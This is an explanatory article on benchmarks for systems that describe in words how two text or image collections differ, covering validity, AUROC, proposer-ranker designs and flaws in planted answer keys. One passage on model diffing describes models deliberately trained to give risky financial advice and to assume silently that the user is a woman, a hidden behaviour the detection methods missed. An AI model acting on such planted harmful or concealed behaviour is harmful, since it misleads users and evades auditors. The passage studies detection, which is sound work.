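# Benchmarks with planted differences for systems that describe how two datasets differ

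## The task: saying in words how two sets differ

Set difference captioning is the task of stating in words what is more often true of one collection of images or texts than of another. A system receives the two collections and returns short descriptions, such as "people practising yoga" or "contains hyperlinks". Researchers test such systems on paired-set benchmarks. Each problem in a benchmark is a pair of sets, and the benchmark's makers already know one property in which the sets differ, either because they built it into the pair or because of how they collected the items. This planted difference is the correct answer, and a system succeeds when it states the same thing in its own words.

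The text version of the task goes back to *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022), by Zhong, Snell and colleagues. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023), by Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, extended the task to images and gave it its present name. *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (2026), by Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues, applies it to images of pedestrians, vehicles and traffic signs.

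One problem in VisDiffBench, the benchmark of Dunlap and colleagues, has 100 pictures that a search engine returned for "people practicing yoga in a mountainous setting" and another 100 for "people meditating in a mountainous setting". The system must state what distinguishes the yoga pictures (the target set, A) from the meditation pictures (the reference set, B). "Mountain scenery" fits nearly every picture in A, but it is a wrong answer because it fits B just as well. "People meditating" is wrong because it is true of B more often than of A. The right answer is that the people in A are practising yoga, even if a few pictures in A show someone merely sitting on a mat.

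The makers placed this pair in their hardest group, but the top five descriptions from the system they finally adopted all mentioned yoga. A rival system that worked from the pictures' averaged numerical features missed it.

A person could settle the yoga question by checking 200 pictures, but the comparisons people want to make involve thousands of items, more than anyone will look through. ImageNet, for example, is a large collection of labelled photographs on which researchers train image classifiers, and ImageNetV2 is a later attempt to repeat its collection procedure. Classifiers trained on the first lose 11 to 14 per cent accuracy on the second, for reasons that had remained unclear. When Dunlap and colleagues compared the two collections, the top description was "photos taken from Instagram". They conjecture that the newer photographs date partly from the years in which Instagram grew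 from 50 to 300 million users, but this is a guess about the cause of the accuracy drop, which the comparison does not test. The same procedure can compare the images a classifier gets wrong with those it gets right, to look for a failure mode, a describable kind of input on which the model errs more often than elsewhere. Truetsch and colleagues give the more practical example of a company that wants to move its self-driving cars from Boston to Singapore and needs to know what the pedestrians there look like.

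Truetsch and colleagues point out that without a reference set to compare against, a description of a large image collection is either trivial ("there are cars") or too long to use.

Image difference captioning is an older, similar task that compares two single images. *MinCU* (2026), a benchmark for this task, describes the input as a pair of similar images and the output as a sentence about what differs between them. *VDiff-Bench* (2026) has models pick the observed change from several plausible statements that humans have verified. In this task, any visible change can be a correct answer. A yoga picture and a meditation picture also differ in countless ways, such as the weather, the clothes or the camera angle, but nearly all of these differences are particular to those two pictures. One could caption every pair made of one image from each set and look for differences that recur. For the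 yoga problem, that takes 100 × 100 = 10,000 comparisons, and the number grows with the product of the two set sizes. Truetsch and colleagues add that somebody would then have to condense the resulting fragments.

### Validity and AUROC

"More often true" needs a number. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, call theirs validity. For a hypothesis h, which is any candidate description that a system puts forward,

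V(h) = average of T(h, x) over the items x in A − average of T(h, x) over the items x in B

where T(h, x) is the certainty, between 0 and 1, that h is true of item x. They obtained T by asking three paid online workers and averaging their replies. For the hypothesis "mentions about family", the sentence "My daughter loves me" gets a value near 1 and "I'm going to school" a value near 0.

If every judgement is yes or no, V is the share of items in A that fit the description minus the share in B that do. A description that is true of 70 of 100 items in A and 30 of 100 items in B has a validity of 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.4. V ranges from 1 (true of everything in A and nothing in B) to −1 (the reverse), and is 0 when the property is equally common in both. Shares of 40 and 0 per cent, or 100 and 60 per cent, also give 0.4, so V alone doesn't show how common the property is.

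Validity works well when each judgement is yes or no, but many automatic detectors give a graded score instead. CLIP, a model that turns both pictures and phrases into lists of numbers, gives a similarity score for any picture and phrase, and there is no natural point on that scale at which "practising yoga" becomes true. We can still use the scores to check whether the pictures in A tend to rank higher than those in B. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this. *Translational biomarker discovery in clinical metabolomics*, a tutorial on medical tests, describes it as the probability that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. Here, the positive cases are the items of A and the negative cases are the items of B, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1.0 means that every item of A outscores every item of B, and 0.5 means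 no separation.

The original text version of the task used a similar measure. Zhong, Snell and colleagues drew one text from each set, asked which of the two fitted the description better, and called the share of correct answers "classification accuracy". The idea is that a good description lets a person tell the two sets apart.

For a perfect yes/no detector, AUROC and validity carry the same information. Let a be the share of A for which the description is true and b the share of B, and let the detector give 1 where it is true and 0 where it is false. Now draw one item from each set. The item from A scores higher if the description is true of it and false of the other, which happens with probability a(1 − b). The two tie if the description is true of both or of neither, with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Counting ties half,

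AUROC = a(1 − b) + ½[ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)] = ½ + (a − b)/2 = 0.5 + V/2

In the example, the item from A wins outright in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 per cent of draws. Ties make up another 21 + 21 = 42 per cent, and counting half of them adds 21 per cent. The total is 70 per cent, which matches the 0.70 that the formula gives for V = 0.4.

Real detectors make mistakes, which pull the AUROC towards 0.5. If the detector is right about each item only 80 per cent of the time, it returns yes for 62 per cent of A and 38 per cent of B. The measured V then falls from 0.4 to 0.24 and the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.62, although the sets have not changed. In the comparison of Singapore with Boston, Truetsch and colleagues report AUROC values of only about 0.54 to 0.55 for hypotheses about work vests, construction zones and T-shirts. With a perfect yes/no detector, 0.547 would mean a gap of about 9 percentage points. With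 the graded similarity scores that they used, the low value may come from a small difference between the cities or from a detector that recognises vests poorly, and the AUROC alone is not enough to tell which.

### Proposer and ranker

A system needs a way to generate descriptions as well as a formula for scoring them. It cannot try every possible English phrase, and when the first systems appeared, the models that wrote good phrases could not take in whole datasets. Zhong, Snell and colleagues therefore split the work in two, and most later systems have done the same. A proposer reads small samples of both sets and writes hypotheses. A ranker (called a verifier or validator in the text papers) then checks each hypothesis on many more items and orders the list.

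In VisDiff, the system of Dunlap and colleagues, the steps for the yoga pair run as follows.

1. The system draws 20 pictures at random from A and 20 from B.
2. An image captioning model, BLIP-2, writes a caption for each of the 40 pictures.
3. The language model GPT-4 receives the two groups of captions, without the pictures, and writes ten hypotheses about what is more often true of group A.
4. The system repeats this twice with fresh samples and pools the results, up to 30 hypotheses in all.
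5. CLIP computes the similarity of every hypothesis to every picture in both full sets.
6. The system calculates an AUROC for each hypothesis, discards those whose scores do not differ significantly between the sets, and sorts the rest.

The output is a ranked list of phrases. The last stage takes little computation because CLIP processes each picture and each phrase only once. For 200 pictures and 30 phrases, that means 230 computations, whereas a model that answers a separate question about each picture-phrase pair would need 6,000.

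The text systems differ mainly in how many texts and hypotheses they use. The 2022 proposer, a version of GPT-3, had room for only five texts from each set, so Zhong, Snell and colleagues first trained a classifier to tell the sets apart and drew some of the samples from the texts it was most confident about. They collected 60 hypotheses per problem, and a second model checked each one on 400 random pairs of texts.

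Even a capable proposer's hypotheses need checking, because a difference between two samples may not hold for the full sets. Suppose half of the pictures in each set include a backpack, so that the true validity of "people with backpacks" is 0. In about 4 per cent of draws of 20 pictures from each set, backpacks will still appear in at least six more pictures from A than from B. A photograph has many incidental properties like this, and a few of them will look like differences in almost any sample. The proposer can't tell these accidents from real differences because it never sees the other pictures. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues found that many of their proposer's hypotheses had a validity of zero or below.

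Dunlap and colleagues ran the system without its ranker to measure how much that check improves the answers. On the 50 hardest pairs of VisDiffBench, where a judge scores each answer from 0 to 1, the first answer averaged 0.54 without the ranker and 0.61 with it. The best of the first five answers averaged 0.68 without it and 0.80 with it.

Both the proposer and the ranker can fail. The ranker can only order what the proposer has written, so a property missing from the captions is lost. For example, the captions for two sets of cupcakes, one topped with buttercream and the other with fondant, were too generic to mention the topping. The ranker relies on CLIP, which handles positions badly ("a plant to the left of the couch") and sometimes scores overly specific descriptions too highly. With birds in A and aeroplanes in B, "Images of seagulls in flight" got a higher AUROC than "birds in flight",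 even though the latter covers more of A.

Current models accept many more images at once, so a single model can propose and rank differences in one pass. Truetsch and colleagues tested this by giving one model 100 images from each set. On pictures from the web, its first answers averaged 0.64, against 0.73 for the two-stage version with the same model as proposer. On sets sorted by human annotations, the gap was smaller, at 0.53 against 0.56. They attribute the difference to the web sets containing more stray images, which a ranker can average out over the full sets. The single pass is much faster on large datasets, so it may suit someone who only wants quick ideas.

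### Why the makers plant an answer

Running two systems on a real comparison doesn't reliably show which is better, because the difference they are meant to find is unknown. There is also usually more than one true answer. For example, according to Dunlap and colleagues, "birthday party" and "people posing for a picture" both validly distinguish ImageNetV2's dining table images from those in the original ImageNet, but the second separates the two sets better.

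Validity partly makes up for the lack of an answer key, since anyone can measure it for a given hypothesis without one. But human checking is slow, and Zhong, Snell and colleagues put its cost at about $10 per description in the slides for the 2022 paper. A description can also be valid but uninformative. If A holds the higher-scoring essays of a school class and B the lower-scoring ones, "achieves higher scores" has a V of 1 but gives a teacher no information about style, as Zhong, Zhang and colleagues note. The biggest problem is that a high V for one description doesn't show what the system has overlooked.

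Benchmark makers choose a property first, then generate or collect two sets that differ in it. Because the answer is known before any system runs, a language model can cheaply compare each hypothesis with it, and evaluators can tell when a system has missed the difference.

The drawback is that these benchmarks test only for differences their makers chose. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues concede that results on their synthetic problems might not reflect how useful a system is in real applications. Dunlap and colleagues note that most differences in VisDiffBench concern objects, styles and actions, and that none concern an object's position, its size or the quality of the image, so a system could fail to notice blurred images without losing points.

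Scoring against a planted answer can also penalise a better one. Zhong, Snell and colleagues ran their system on a public collection of spam and ordinary text messages, and it returned the description that spam "has a higher number of hyperlinks". They then tested a classifier that had been trained on that collection and was 99 per cent accurate on messages of the same kind. They gave it ten messages about their own research, all containing links. The classifier labelled all ten as spam, then labelled them all as ordinary when the links were removed. If a benchmark's reference description for this pair were "is spam", the answer about hyperlinks would not match, even though it exposed the fault in the classifier.

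## Text collections: the D3 tasks, SynD5 and OpenD5

Spam text messages are also one of the 54 D3 tasks, with the reference description "is a spam". People had sorted the messages into spam and ordinary messages years earlier, and Zhong, Snell and colleagues used those labels as the answer, so the difference was not planted. In 2023, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues made SynD5 by having language models write texts to order, so they knew exactly what differed and by how much. They also put together OpenD5, a collection of real comparisons with no known answers.

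### The D3 tasks

The D3 tasks are 54 binary classification tasks, each a collection of texts that people have sorted into two classes, usually to train or test a classifier. Zhong, Snell and colleagues took them from an earlier collection of tasks by the same first author. The texts in the positive class become set A and those in the negative class become set B. Each positive class came with an average of 2.2 short descriptions by human annotators, which serve as the reference descriptions. The tasks cover the topics of news stories and research abstracts, grammatical errors, stances on abortion or Hillary Clinton, types of question, and the needs of people in an emergency. D3 matches the initials of "Describe Distributional Differences", the name under which the researchers released their code.

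Pairs made this way are easy to produce and consist of real text, but their makers do not control how large the difference is or what else differs between the two classes.

The researchers first tried to match answers automatically with BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are. It gave their best system 0.930 and their worst 0.899, which is the right order but hard to interpret, so they rated the answers by hand. Five systems each gave five descriptions for every task, 1,350 in all. The researchers did the rating themselves without knowing which system had written what. A description got an A if it had mostly the same meaning as one of the human descriptions, a B if it was close but different, a C if it was strongly correlated with the right answer but meant something else, and a D if it was unrelated. The best rating among the five descriptions counts as the system's result on a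 task. These are some results of the best system:

| Reference description | Best of the system's five answers | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| is related to sports | is about sports | A |
| is about math or science | is about science | B |
| describes a situation where people need shelter | is about earthquake | C |
| asks about an entity | contains a word that rhymes with "tree" | D |
| contains subjective opinions | is a review of a movie | D |

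The match rates in the paper's abstract (7, 61 and 76 per cent) count A and B together:

| System | Tasks rated A | Tasks rated B | A or B, share of 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller GPT-3, no fine-tuning, no ranker | 4 | 0 | 7% |
| Smaller GPT-3, no fine-tuning, with ranker | 11 | 6 | 31% |
| Smaller GPT-3, fine-tuned, with ranker | 22 | 11 | 61% |
| Largest GPT-3, fine-tuned, with ranker | 31 | 10 | 76% |
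| Training phrases only, with ranker | 5 | 5 | 19% |

If only A's count, the best system's score drops from 76 to 57 per cent. If only its first description counts, it gets an A on 13 tasks (24 per cent) and a B on another 19.

Zhong, Snell and colleagues fine-tuned the proposer on a set of planted differences. They wrote 302 hypotheses with GPT-3's help, such as "contains a number" or "loves school", had GPT-3 write 15 texts to fit each one, and paid three workers per text to check that it did. They then trained the proposer to recover a hypothesis from five texts that fit it and five that don't. A model trained like this might repeat memorised phrases that happen to fit the test tasks. The control for this, in the last row of the table, is a "proposer" that can only return the 302 training hypotheses. It reaches 19 per cent, so memorised phrases alone can't explain the 61 per cent.

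The reference descriptions are sometimes wrong. Several research groups had used the SUBJ dataset to test whether models can tell subjective sentences from objective ones. The D3 references for its two classes are "contains subjective opinions" and "is a more objective description of what happened". The system answered "is a review of a movie" and "is a plot summary of a film", and these answers account for two of its six D's. The researchers checked the 2004 paper that introduced SUBJ and found that the subjective sentences were 5,000 snippets from film reviews and the objective ones were 5,000 sentences from plot summaries. The system's answers therefore describe the texts more accurately than the references do.

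Other ratings seem too generous. For example, "is about learning something new" got a B for the reference "contains a definition", so it counts as a match. With only 54 tasks, each such decision changes the match rate by almost two percentage points.

### SynD5

SynD5 stands for synthetic D5. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues use the name D5 for a version of the task in which the user also states a goal. For example, a doctor comparing two groups of patients' reports might want to learn about side effects, so a difference in sentence length would be irrelevant. SynD5 tests whether a system can find the difference the user asked about when another difference is easier to see.

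SynD5 has 300 problems built from a pool of 54,000 texts that GPT-4 and Claude wrote. Each text combines one of 14 topics, one of 9 genres and one of 7 languages. For example, one is a French rap about a sports team recruiting athletes. To make a problem, the researchers chose two of these three dimensions at random. One is the subject of the goal, and the other is the distractor, a real difference that is irrelevant to the goal. They then drew two values for each chosen dimension and picked ten matching texts for each set.

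Suppose the goal is to find how the sets differ in topic, and the distractor is language. All ten texts in A are in English and all ten in B are in French. The topics can be less consistent, because the share of on-topic texts is set to 60, 80 or 100 per cent. At 80 per cent, eight texts in A are about sports and eight in B are about art. The reference description is "is sports-related".

"Is in English" is true of everything in A and nothing in B, so its validity is 1. "Is sports-related" can have a validity of at most 0.8, and less if any of the leftover texts in B are about sports. A ranker that sorts by validity therefore puts the wrong answer first, and a more accurate ranker does so more reliably. (At 100 per cent, the two hypotheses tie.) In the system that Zhong, Zhang and colleagues built, the ranker checks hypotheses against the texts without access to the user's goal, which only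 the proposer reads. If one of the proposer's 60 hypotheses is about language, an accurate ranker will choose it, which may partly explain the low scores.

The system gives one answer per problem, and Claude judges whether it is equivalent to the reference. The researchers tested eight variants of the system, covering every combination of two proposers, with or without the goal, and with or without the ranker. Without the ranker, the system returns one of its hypotheses at random. Without the goal, it receives only a general request to explain how the sets differ. The researchers repeated the scoring twice, once with GPT-3 as the judge and once with a looser criterion that also accepts answers related to the reference.

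| Proposer | Goal | Ranker | Equivalent, Claude as judge | Equivalent, GPT-3 as judge | Equivalent or related, Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | yes | yes | 27% | 23% | 53% |
| GPT-4 | no | yes | 15% | 9% | 43% |
| GPT-4 | yes | no | 8% | 6% | 24% |
| GPT-4 | no | no | 5% | 2% | 24% |
| GPT-3 | yes | yes | 12% | 6% | 46% |
| GPT-3 | no | yes | 2% | 1% | 23% |
| GPT-3 | yes | no | 4% | 3% | 24% |
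| GPT-3 | no | no | 1% | 0% | 16% |

The paper gives the benefit of the goal as 12 per cent, meaning the 12 percentage points between 15 and 27 per cent. With the goal, roughly 81 problems are solved instead of 45, a relative increase of 80 per cent.

Without the goal, "is in English" is a good answer to the question the system received, and it is the best one by validity. Scoring it as wrong makes sense as a test of whether the goal has an effect, but the low score of 15 per cent in this condition does not show that the system is bad at finding differences.

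The goal and the ranker help under either judge, though the GPT-3 judge is stricter throughout. With the looser criterion, the best score nearly doubles to 53 per cent, probably partly because the real topics in SynD5 are narrower than "sports". They include "sports team recruiting athletes", and the judge's instructions give such a pair (sports in general and a sports team recruiting members) as an example of "related". Under the strict criterion, a system that names only the general subject gets no credit. The goal makes no difference in only one comparison, also under the looser criterion, where GPT-4 without a ranker scores 24 per cent with or without the goal.

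Results on generated texts might not carry over to human writing, so the researchers built a second version from New York Times articles, with nine topics and ten locations as the two dimensions. Scores were about twice as high as on the generated texts. With the goal and the ranker, GPT-4 reached 55 per cent and GPT-3.5-turbo 61, against 28 and 24 without the goal. The labels in this version are broad, such as politics or the arts, which may make them easier to match exactly.

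The distractor also causes older statistical methods to fail. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier based on word counts, can list the words that best separate two sets, and the researchers compared those lists with their own system's answers. The lists work when single words reveal the difference, as "yo" does for rap. But when one set is in English, the other is in German, and the goal is to find a difference in topic, the list contains words like "the" and "die", which separate the sets almost perfectly but don't show how their topics differ.

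These scores don't show what current models can do, because the proposers date from 2022 and 2023 and far stronger models have replaced them. The problems also have limits that don't depend on the model. With only ten texts per set, a proposer can read most or all of a problem at once, so SynD5 hardly tests whether a system can find a difference spread thinly over thousands of texts. Each problem also has exactly one designed distractor, along one of three predefined dimensions, whereas two real collections differ at once in many unwanted ways that nobody has listed.

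### OpenD5

OpenD5 consists of 675 comparisons that someone might want to make in practice. Two of the researchers went through survey papers, course materials, a decade of conference proceedings and public datasets, and collecting and preparing the texts took nine months. Of the problems, 278 come from the social sciences, 169 from the humanities, 131 from machine learning, 87 from business and 10 from health. A set has about 17,000 texts on average. One problem compares lies with honest messages in games of Diplomacy, and another compares airline reviews by first-class and economy passengers. Each problem comes with a written goal that explains where the texts come from, who is asking and what that person wants to know. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues offer 37 additional problems in the OpenD5 repository and invite others to contribute more.

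OpenD5 has no reference descriptions. Its makers deliberately kept problems whose answers they didn't know, because those are the problems people would use such a system for. Evaluators can therefore only check the descriptions a system returns, one by one, for validity and relevance to the goal.

Each set is split into two halves for the validity check. The system gets only the exploration half, and evaluators test its findings on the validation half. They need separate texts because a system that tries many hypotheses and keeps the best is partly selecting for luck. Suppose a system checks 60 hypotheses on 200 texts per set, and each hypothesis is true of half the texts in both sets. Every hypothesis has a true validity of 0, but if their errors are independent, the highest measured validity will typically be about 0.12. On fresh texts, that same hypothesis will average 0.

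On the validation half, validity comes from paid human raters, who choose among five grades from "certainly yes" (1) to "certainly no" (0), or mark the question as confusing, which pulls the average towards 0.5. Because ratings cost money, the researchers used fewer than 200 texts for each description and ran a one-sided t-test to see whether the result could be chance. In its usual form, the test divides the measured validity by its standard error,

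t = V / √(s²_A / n_A + s²_B / n_B)

where s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of the ratings in the two samples and n_A and n_B are the numbers of texts. The p-value is the probability of a t at least this large if the true validity is 0. The test is one-sided because a description that is more often true of B than of A is simply wrong. With 100 texts from each set and a standard deviation of 0.35 in both, a measured validity of 0.16 gives t = 3.2 and a p-value below 0.001. A measured validity of 0.03 gives t = 0.6 and a p-value of about 0.27, so small differences need many more ratings before anyone can confirm them.

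Each hypothesis gets a relevance score of 0, 1 or 2. If the goal is to learn how the style of good school essays differs from that of weaker ones, "write in first person" gets a 2, "use the word 'I'" gets a 1 because it only hints at style, and "argue for abortion" gets a 0. Three of the researchers rated 400 hypotheses from GPT-3 without knowing which ones came from a prompt that included the goal. When the prompt included the goal, 79 per cent of the hypotheses got a 2, compared with 52 per cent when it didn't.

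That gap depends a good deal on who does the rating. The three researchers agreed with each other only moderately. Paid online workers rated the same hypotheses 1.56 on average with the goal and 1.44 without it, compared with the researchers' 1.68 and 1.20. The workers' scores barely correlated with the researchers' (0.10, where 1 would mean the same order). GPT-4's ratings correlated better with the researchers', at 0.45. The average was higher with the goal whoever did the rating, so the direction of the gap is fairly reliable, though its size is not.

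OpenD5 can't be used to measure accuracy because its problems have no right answers on record. Evaluators can judge the validity and relevance of a system's descriptions, but they can't tell from these what the system missed or whether it found the same difference several times. On airline reviews, for example, the system gave one description about rude, unprofessional staff and another about rude, unhelpful staff, and each would pass both checks.

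In a small side experiment, the researchers wrote their own hypotheses for 30 to 50 pairs of small text groups from Wikipedia and compared them with GPT-3's. In about a third of the cases, the humans had a valid hypothesis that GPT-3 hadn't produced, and in nearly every case GPT-3 had one that the humans had missed.

The system returned 3,296 descriptions when run on all of OpenD5. Having human raters check every one was too expensive, so the researchers picked 21 and spent about $1,500 on checking them. Thirteen passed, at a threshold meant to keep the expected share of false findings below 10 per cent. This result does not give the system's success rate, because the researchers had chosen descriptions that were relevant, needed no expert knowledge and looked likely to pass.

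Several of the 13 come from the machine-learning problems. Some of these problems compare two datasets, or one model's writing with another's, and others compare the inputs a model gets right with those it gets wrong. One problem involved two models that judged whether a viewpoint supports or undermines a claim. Among viewpoints that undermine the claim, "language that is positive or uplifting" was more common in those that only the first model misjudged (validity 0.12). This model may have been reacting to the tone of the sentence and ignoring its logical relation to the claim.

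Another case involves SNLI and MNLI, two datasets of sentence pairs used to train models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers trained one model on each and compared their errors on MNLI. The examples that only the SNLI model got right more often had "an informal tone" (validity 0.08). The researchers suggest that MNLI may contain more informal language, so the model trained on it handles such examples better. But in that case, informal examples should be more common among those that only the MNLI model got right. Either the explanation or the labelling of the two sets must be reversed. The mix-up passes both OpenD5 checks, but a planted answer would have exposed it immediately.

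The two datasets also show how a planted answer can be too narrow. SNLI's sentences are based on image captions, and the 2022 system of Zhong, Snell and colleagues reported that SNLI "describes a picture". The 2023 system reported that SNLI sentences more often involve "physical activity, such as walking, playing, climbing, or biking" (validity 0.13). This is also true, presumably because people photograph each other doing such things. If "describes a picture" were the reference description, the physical activity answer would count as a correlated miss.

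The 13 confirmed differences are small. Their validity ranges from 0.03 to 0.21, with a median of 0.09, while the on-topic share in SynD5 is never below 60 per cent. A real difference in OpenD5 might be that one set mentions something in 20 per cent of its texts and the other in 11 per cent, which is much harder to notice than a set where eight out of ten texts are about sports. The system's own ranker gave a higher validity than the human estimate in all 13 cases, by a factor of about 2.5 on average, partly because the researchers chose descriptions that looked strong.

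### Text systems since 2025

Newer systems often replace the proposer with a fixed list of concepts. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) get this list from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild a language model's internal activity from many units, only a few of which may be active at once. Because of that restriction, each unit tends to respond to one recognisable concept, such as mentions of dogs, and a language model writes a label for it. The list has 61,521 labelled units. A language model reads every text in both sets, and the autoencoder records which units become active. For each unit, the system then subtracts the share of texts in B that activate it from the share in A. This is the validity formula with the units as detectors. The system therefore doesn't rely on a proposer noticing differences in a small sample,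 but it can report only concepts that have a unit, and a badly labelled unit gives a misleading answer.

The method was tested on two text collections with known differences. One contains film descriptions with labelled genres, and the other was made by asking a single model the same questions in different tones. GPT-5 compared the top five labels with the known difference and gave 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for an unrelated one. The average was 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for tones. Some labels state the difference directly, as with the action genre. Others need interpretation, such as "Q/A transition points in educational content", which was one of the top labels for an "organized" tone.

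These scores aren't comparable to SynD5's 27 per cent, because the texts, the judge and the scoring rule all differ. The tone collection uses the same questions throughout, so its sets have nothing like SynD5's distractor. On the sports-and-art problem, the largest differences would presumably be in the units for English, and the subtraction doesn't use a goal.

Researchers can control for an unwanted difference statistically. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) builds on HypotheSAEs (Movva et al., 2025). That method turns each text into a list of active units, uses a regression to select the units that best predict which group a text belongs to, and has a language model describe each selected unit in words. Because the selection step is an ordinary statistical model, a researcher can add known properties of the texts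 to it. For example, if the texts in one group tend to be longer, the model can account for length and select units that capture other differences.

This should work when the unwanted difference only partly separates the two sets. It cannot work on SynD5, where language alone determines which set a text is in, so adding topic cannot improve the model's predictions. A system can solve such a problem only by interpreting the wording of the goal. This makes SynD5 a cleaner test of goal-following than it might seem, but a less realistic model of the confounded data that researchers usually have.

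Jiang and colleagues also planted properties within a single collection. They added ten generated texts to 990 ordinary ones. The generated texts had unusual combinations of properties, such as Croatian with lots of emojis or baseball rules in slang. The autoencoder method recovered the combinations. The researchers also had a language model read the whole collection and list properties of the texts. It found the combinations only some of the time, and its answers changed when the texts were shuffled.

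Some benchmarks for tabular data also have planted answers. HypoBench has 194 datasets, most of them tabular, and *CrossTrace* (2026) reports a best discovery rate of 38.8 per cent on it, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) introduces OpenHypBench, which has 351 planted mechanisms in tables of one to ten million rows. Some of its relationships hold only in a subgroup, and others reverse when the groups are pooled. Both kinds are more complicated than anything in SynD5, where every answer is a single property. *Searching for What Matters* also cautions against scoring hypotheses by a fixed answer key alone.

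Researchers can also plant the difference in a model and then compare the texts it generates with those of the original model. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared models with versions further trained to behave in a particular way. They sent 1,000 real user prompts to both versions and looked for differences between the two sets of replies. One method used a language model to compare the replies pair by pair, then grouped the differences that recurred. The other adapted Jiang and colleagues' autoencoder method.

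The first model had learned to give risky financial advice. Both methods found that it gave harmful advice, though the autoencoder method described the advice as "simplified or overly confident". On 500 fresh prompts, the harmful-advice hypothesis applied to only 3.4 per cent of the reply pairs, but whenever it applied, it pointed to the right model. That gives it a validity of about 0.03, as small as the weakest of the 13 confirmed differences in OpenD5. A system that showed its user only the differences with the highest validity would probably have left it out. The pairwise method also found that the retrained model's replies were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens (word fragments) against 496. This difference is real and large, but the extra training wasn't meant to produce it, so an answer key that listed only the financial advice would not credit it.

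The second model had learned to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. Neither method found this. Both instead reported side effects of the training, such as shorter and less detailed replies. When Kempf and colleagues investigated, they found that the model had never stated the assumption in any reply. Few of the prompts gave it an occasion to, and even on those the behaviour was rare and inconsistent. The texts therefore contained little trace of the planted difference, and no system that reads only the texts could have been expected to find it.

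## Image collections: VisDiffBench and AD-Diff Bench

Every text in SynD5 could be written to specification, but VisDiffBench and AD-Diff Bench consist mostly of existing photographs that were searched for or sorted. A photograph chosen because it shows a dog in a park also has a particular breed, season and camera angle, so two sets of photographs can differ in ways that nobody planned. The number of these unplanned differences in a benchmark depends on how its images were collected.

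### VisDiffBench

VisDiffBench has 187 pairs of image sets. Dunlap and colleagues took 37 from ImageNet-R and ImageNet*, two existing collections derived from ImageNet. These mainly cover differences in style, so the researchers built another 150 pairs, called PairedImageSets, from web searches.

ImageNet-R contains renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, such as sketches, sculptures and tattoos. Each of its 14 kinds of rendition gives one pair of image sets, with the name of the kind as the reference description. For "origami", set A has 500 origami figures and set B has 500 ordinary ImageNet images from the same 200 classes. Since both sets draw on the same classes, a description like "pictures of animals" shouldn't separate them by much, although people probably fold some animals more often than others.

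Some category names make awkward answers. The name "art" also fits the paintings and sketches in other categories. The name "deviantart" refers to a website where artists post their work, so a system could accurately describe those 500 images as digital illustrations without naming the site.

ImageNet* consists of synthetic images made with textual inversion, a technique that finds an artificial word that makes an image generator reproduce a particular subject. A prompt such as "a photo of a [word] at dusk" then produces the subject in a chosen condition. VisDiffBench uses 23 of these conditions, including five colours, several kinds of weather and lighting, places such as a forest or a road, and the presence of a person or a flower. Each pair consists of 500 images with the condition and 500 original ImageNet images.

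If B contains ordinary photographs, as described in the paper, then all 23 pairs have a second difference: only A is computer-generated. The description "AI-generated images" would have a validity of 1 but still count as wrong. However, Dunlap and colleagues label the reference set "base" in their supplement, which could mean images generated without any added condition. In that case, the second difference would not exist.

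For the other 150 pairs, GPT-4 wrote the search queries. The researchers asked it for 50 pairs of sentences at each of three levels of difficulty, with only one difference per pair. Their prompt rules out pairs like "Mountains in winter" and "Beaches in summer", because both the scene and the season change. They corrected the difficulty labels by hand and took the top 100 Bing results for each sentence. The results for the first sentence became A, and the judge checks answers against that sentence.

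Many of the pairs follow the rule closely, such as "Green apples in a basket" and "Red apples in a basket", but others change two things at once. "Men playing basketball" and "Women playing volleyball" differ in both the sport and the sex of the players, so "men playing sports" separates the sets about as well as "people playing basketball" does. "Wild horses in American plains" and "Wild zebras in African savannahs" differ in both the animal and the continent.

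A few of the benchmark's descriptions fit both sets. "Acoustic guitars being played" is also true of the pictures in B, which came from a search for classical guitars, because a classical guitar is a kind of acoustic guitar. Taken literally, this description has a validity of about 0. "Men wearing suits" against "Men wearing tuxedos" has a similar problem. The guitar pictures will still differ, since people who caption a photograph "acoustic guitar" usually mean one with steel strings, but then "steel-string guitars" would be a better answer than the benchmark's own.

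Some pairs depend on properties that a picture can hardly show, such as whether a glass contains Merlot or Cabernet Sauvignon, or whether an orchestra is playing Baroque or Classical music. One of the hard pairs is "Poems written in free verse" against "Poems written in sonnet form". VisDiff solved it, with "free verse poetry" as its top answer, probably because some of the pictures contain the words "free verse", perhaps as a worksheet title, and the models read them. If so, VisDiff got the right answer without recognising the form of any poem.

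The 150 pairs also overlap in what they test. Twelve of the 50 medium pairs compare materials, such as wooden and plastic chairs or steel and glass water bottles. Four pairs in the medium and hard groups depend on whether something is shiny or matte, and buttercream appears in two. A system that recognises materials poorly will therefore lose points repeatedly for one weakness.

In the original experiments, GPT-4 also writes VisDiff's hypotheses and serves as the judge. The benchmark consists largely of differences that GPT-4 generated and worded, which may favour systems that use GPT-4 as the proposer. Any advantage is limited because the proposer still has to infer the difference from another model's captions of the photographs.

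VisDiffBench has no separate set of pairs for adjusting a system. Dunlap and colleagues compared different numbers of sampling rounds and sample sizes on the 50 hard pairs, chose three rounds and 20 images, and reported their results on the same pairs. Riccio, Galati and colleagues (2025) reused PairedImageSets in *ImageSet2Text* to test a system that describes one image set at a time. They reasoned that if its descriptions of A and B were detailed enough, VisDiff should be able to find the difference from them. They compared four versions of their system on 15 of the pairs, picked the best one and tested it on all 150, including those 15. Choosing a setup on pairs that are also in the test can make a system look slightly better than it would on new pairs.

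### What three annotators found

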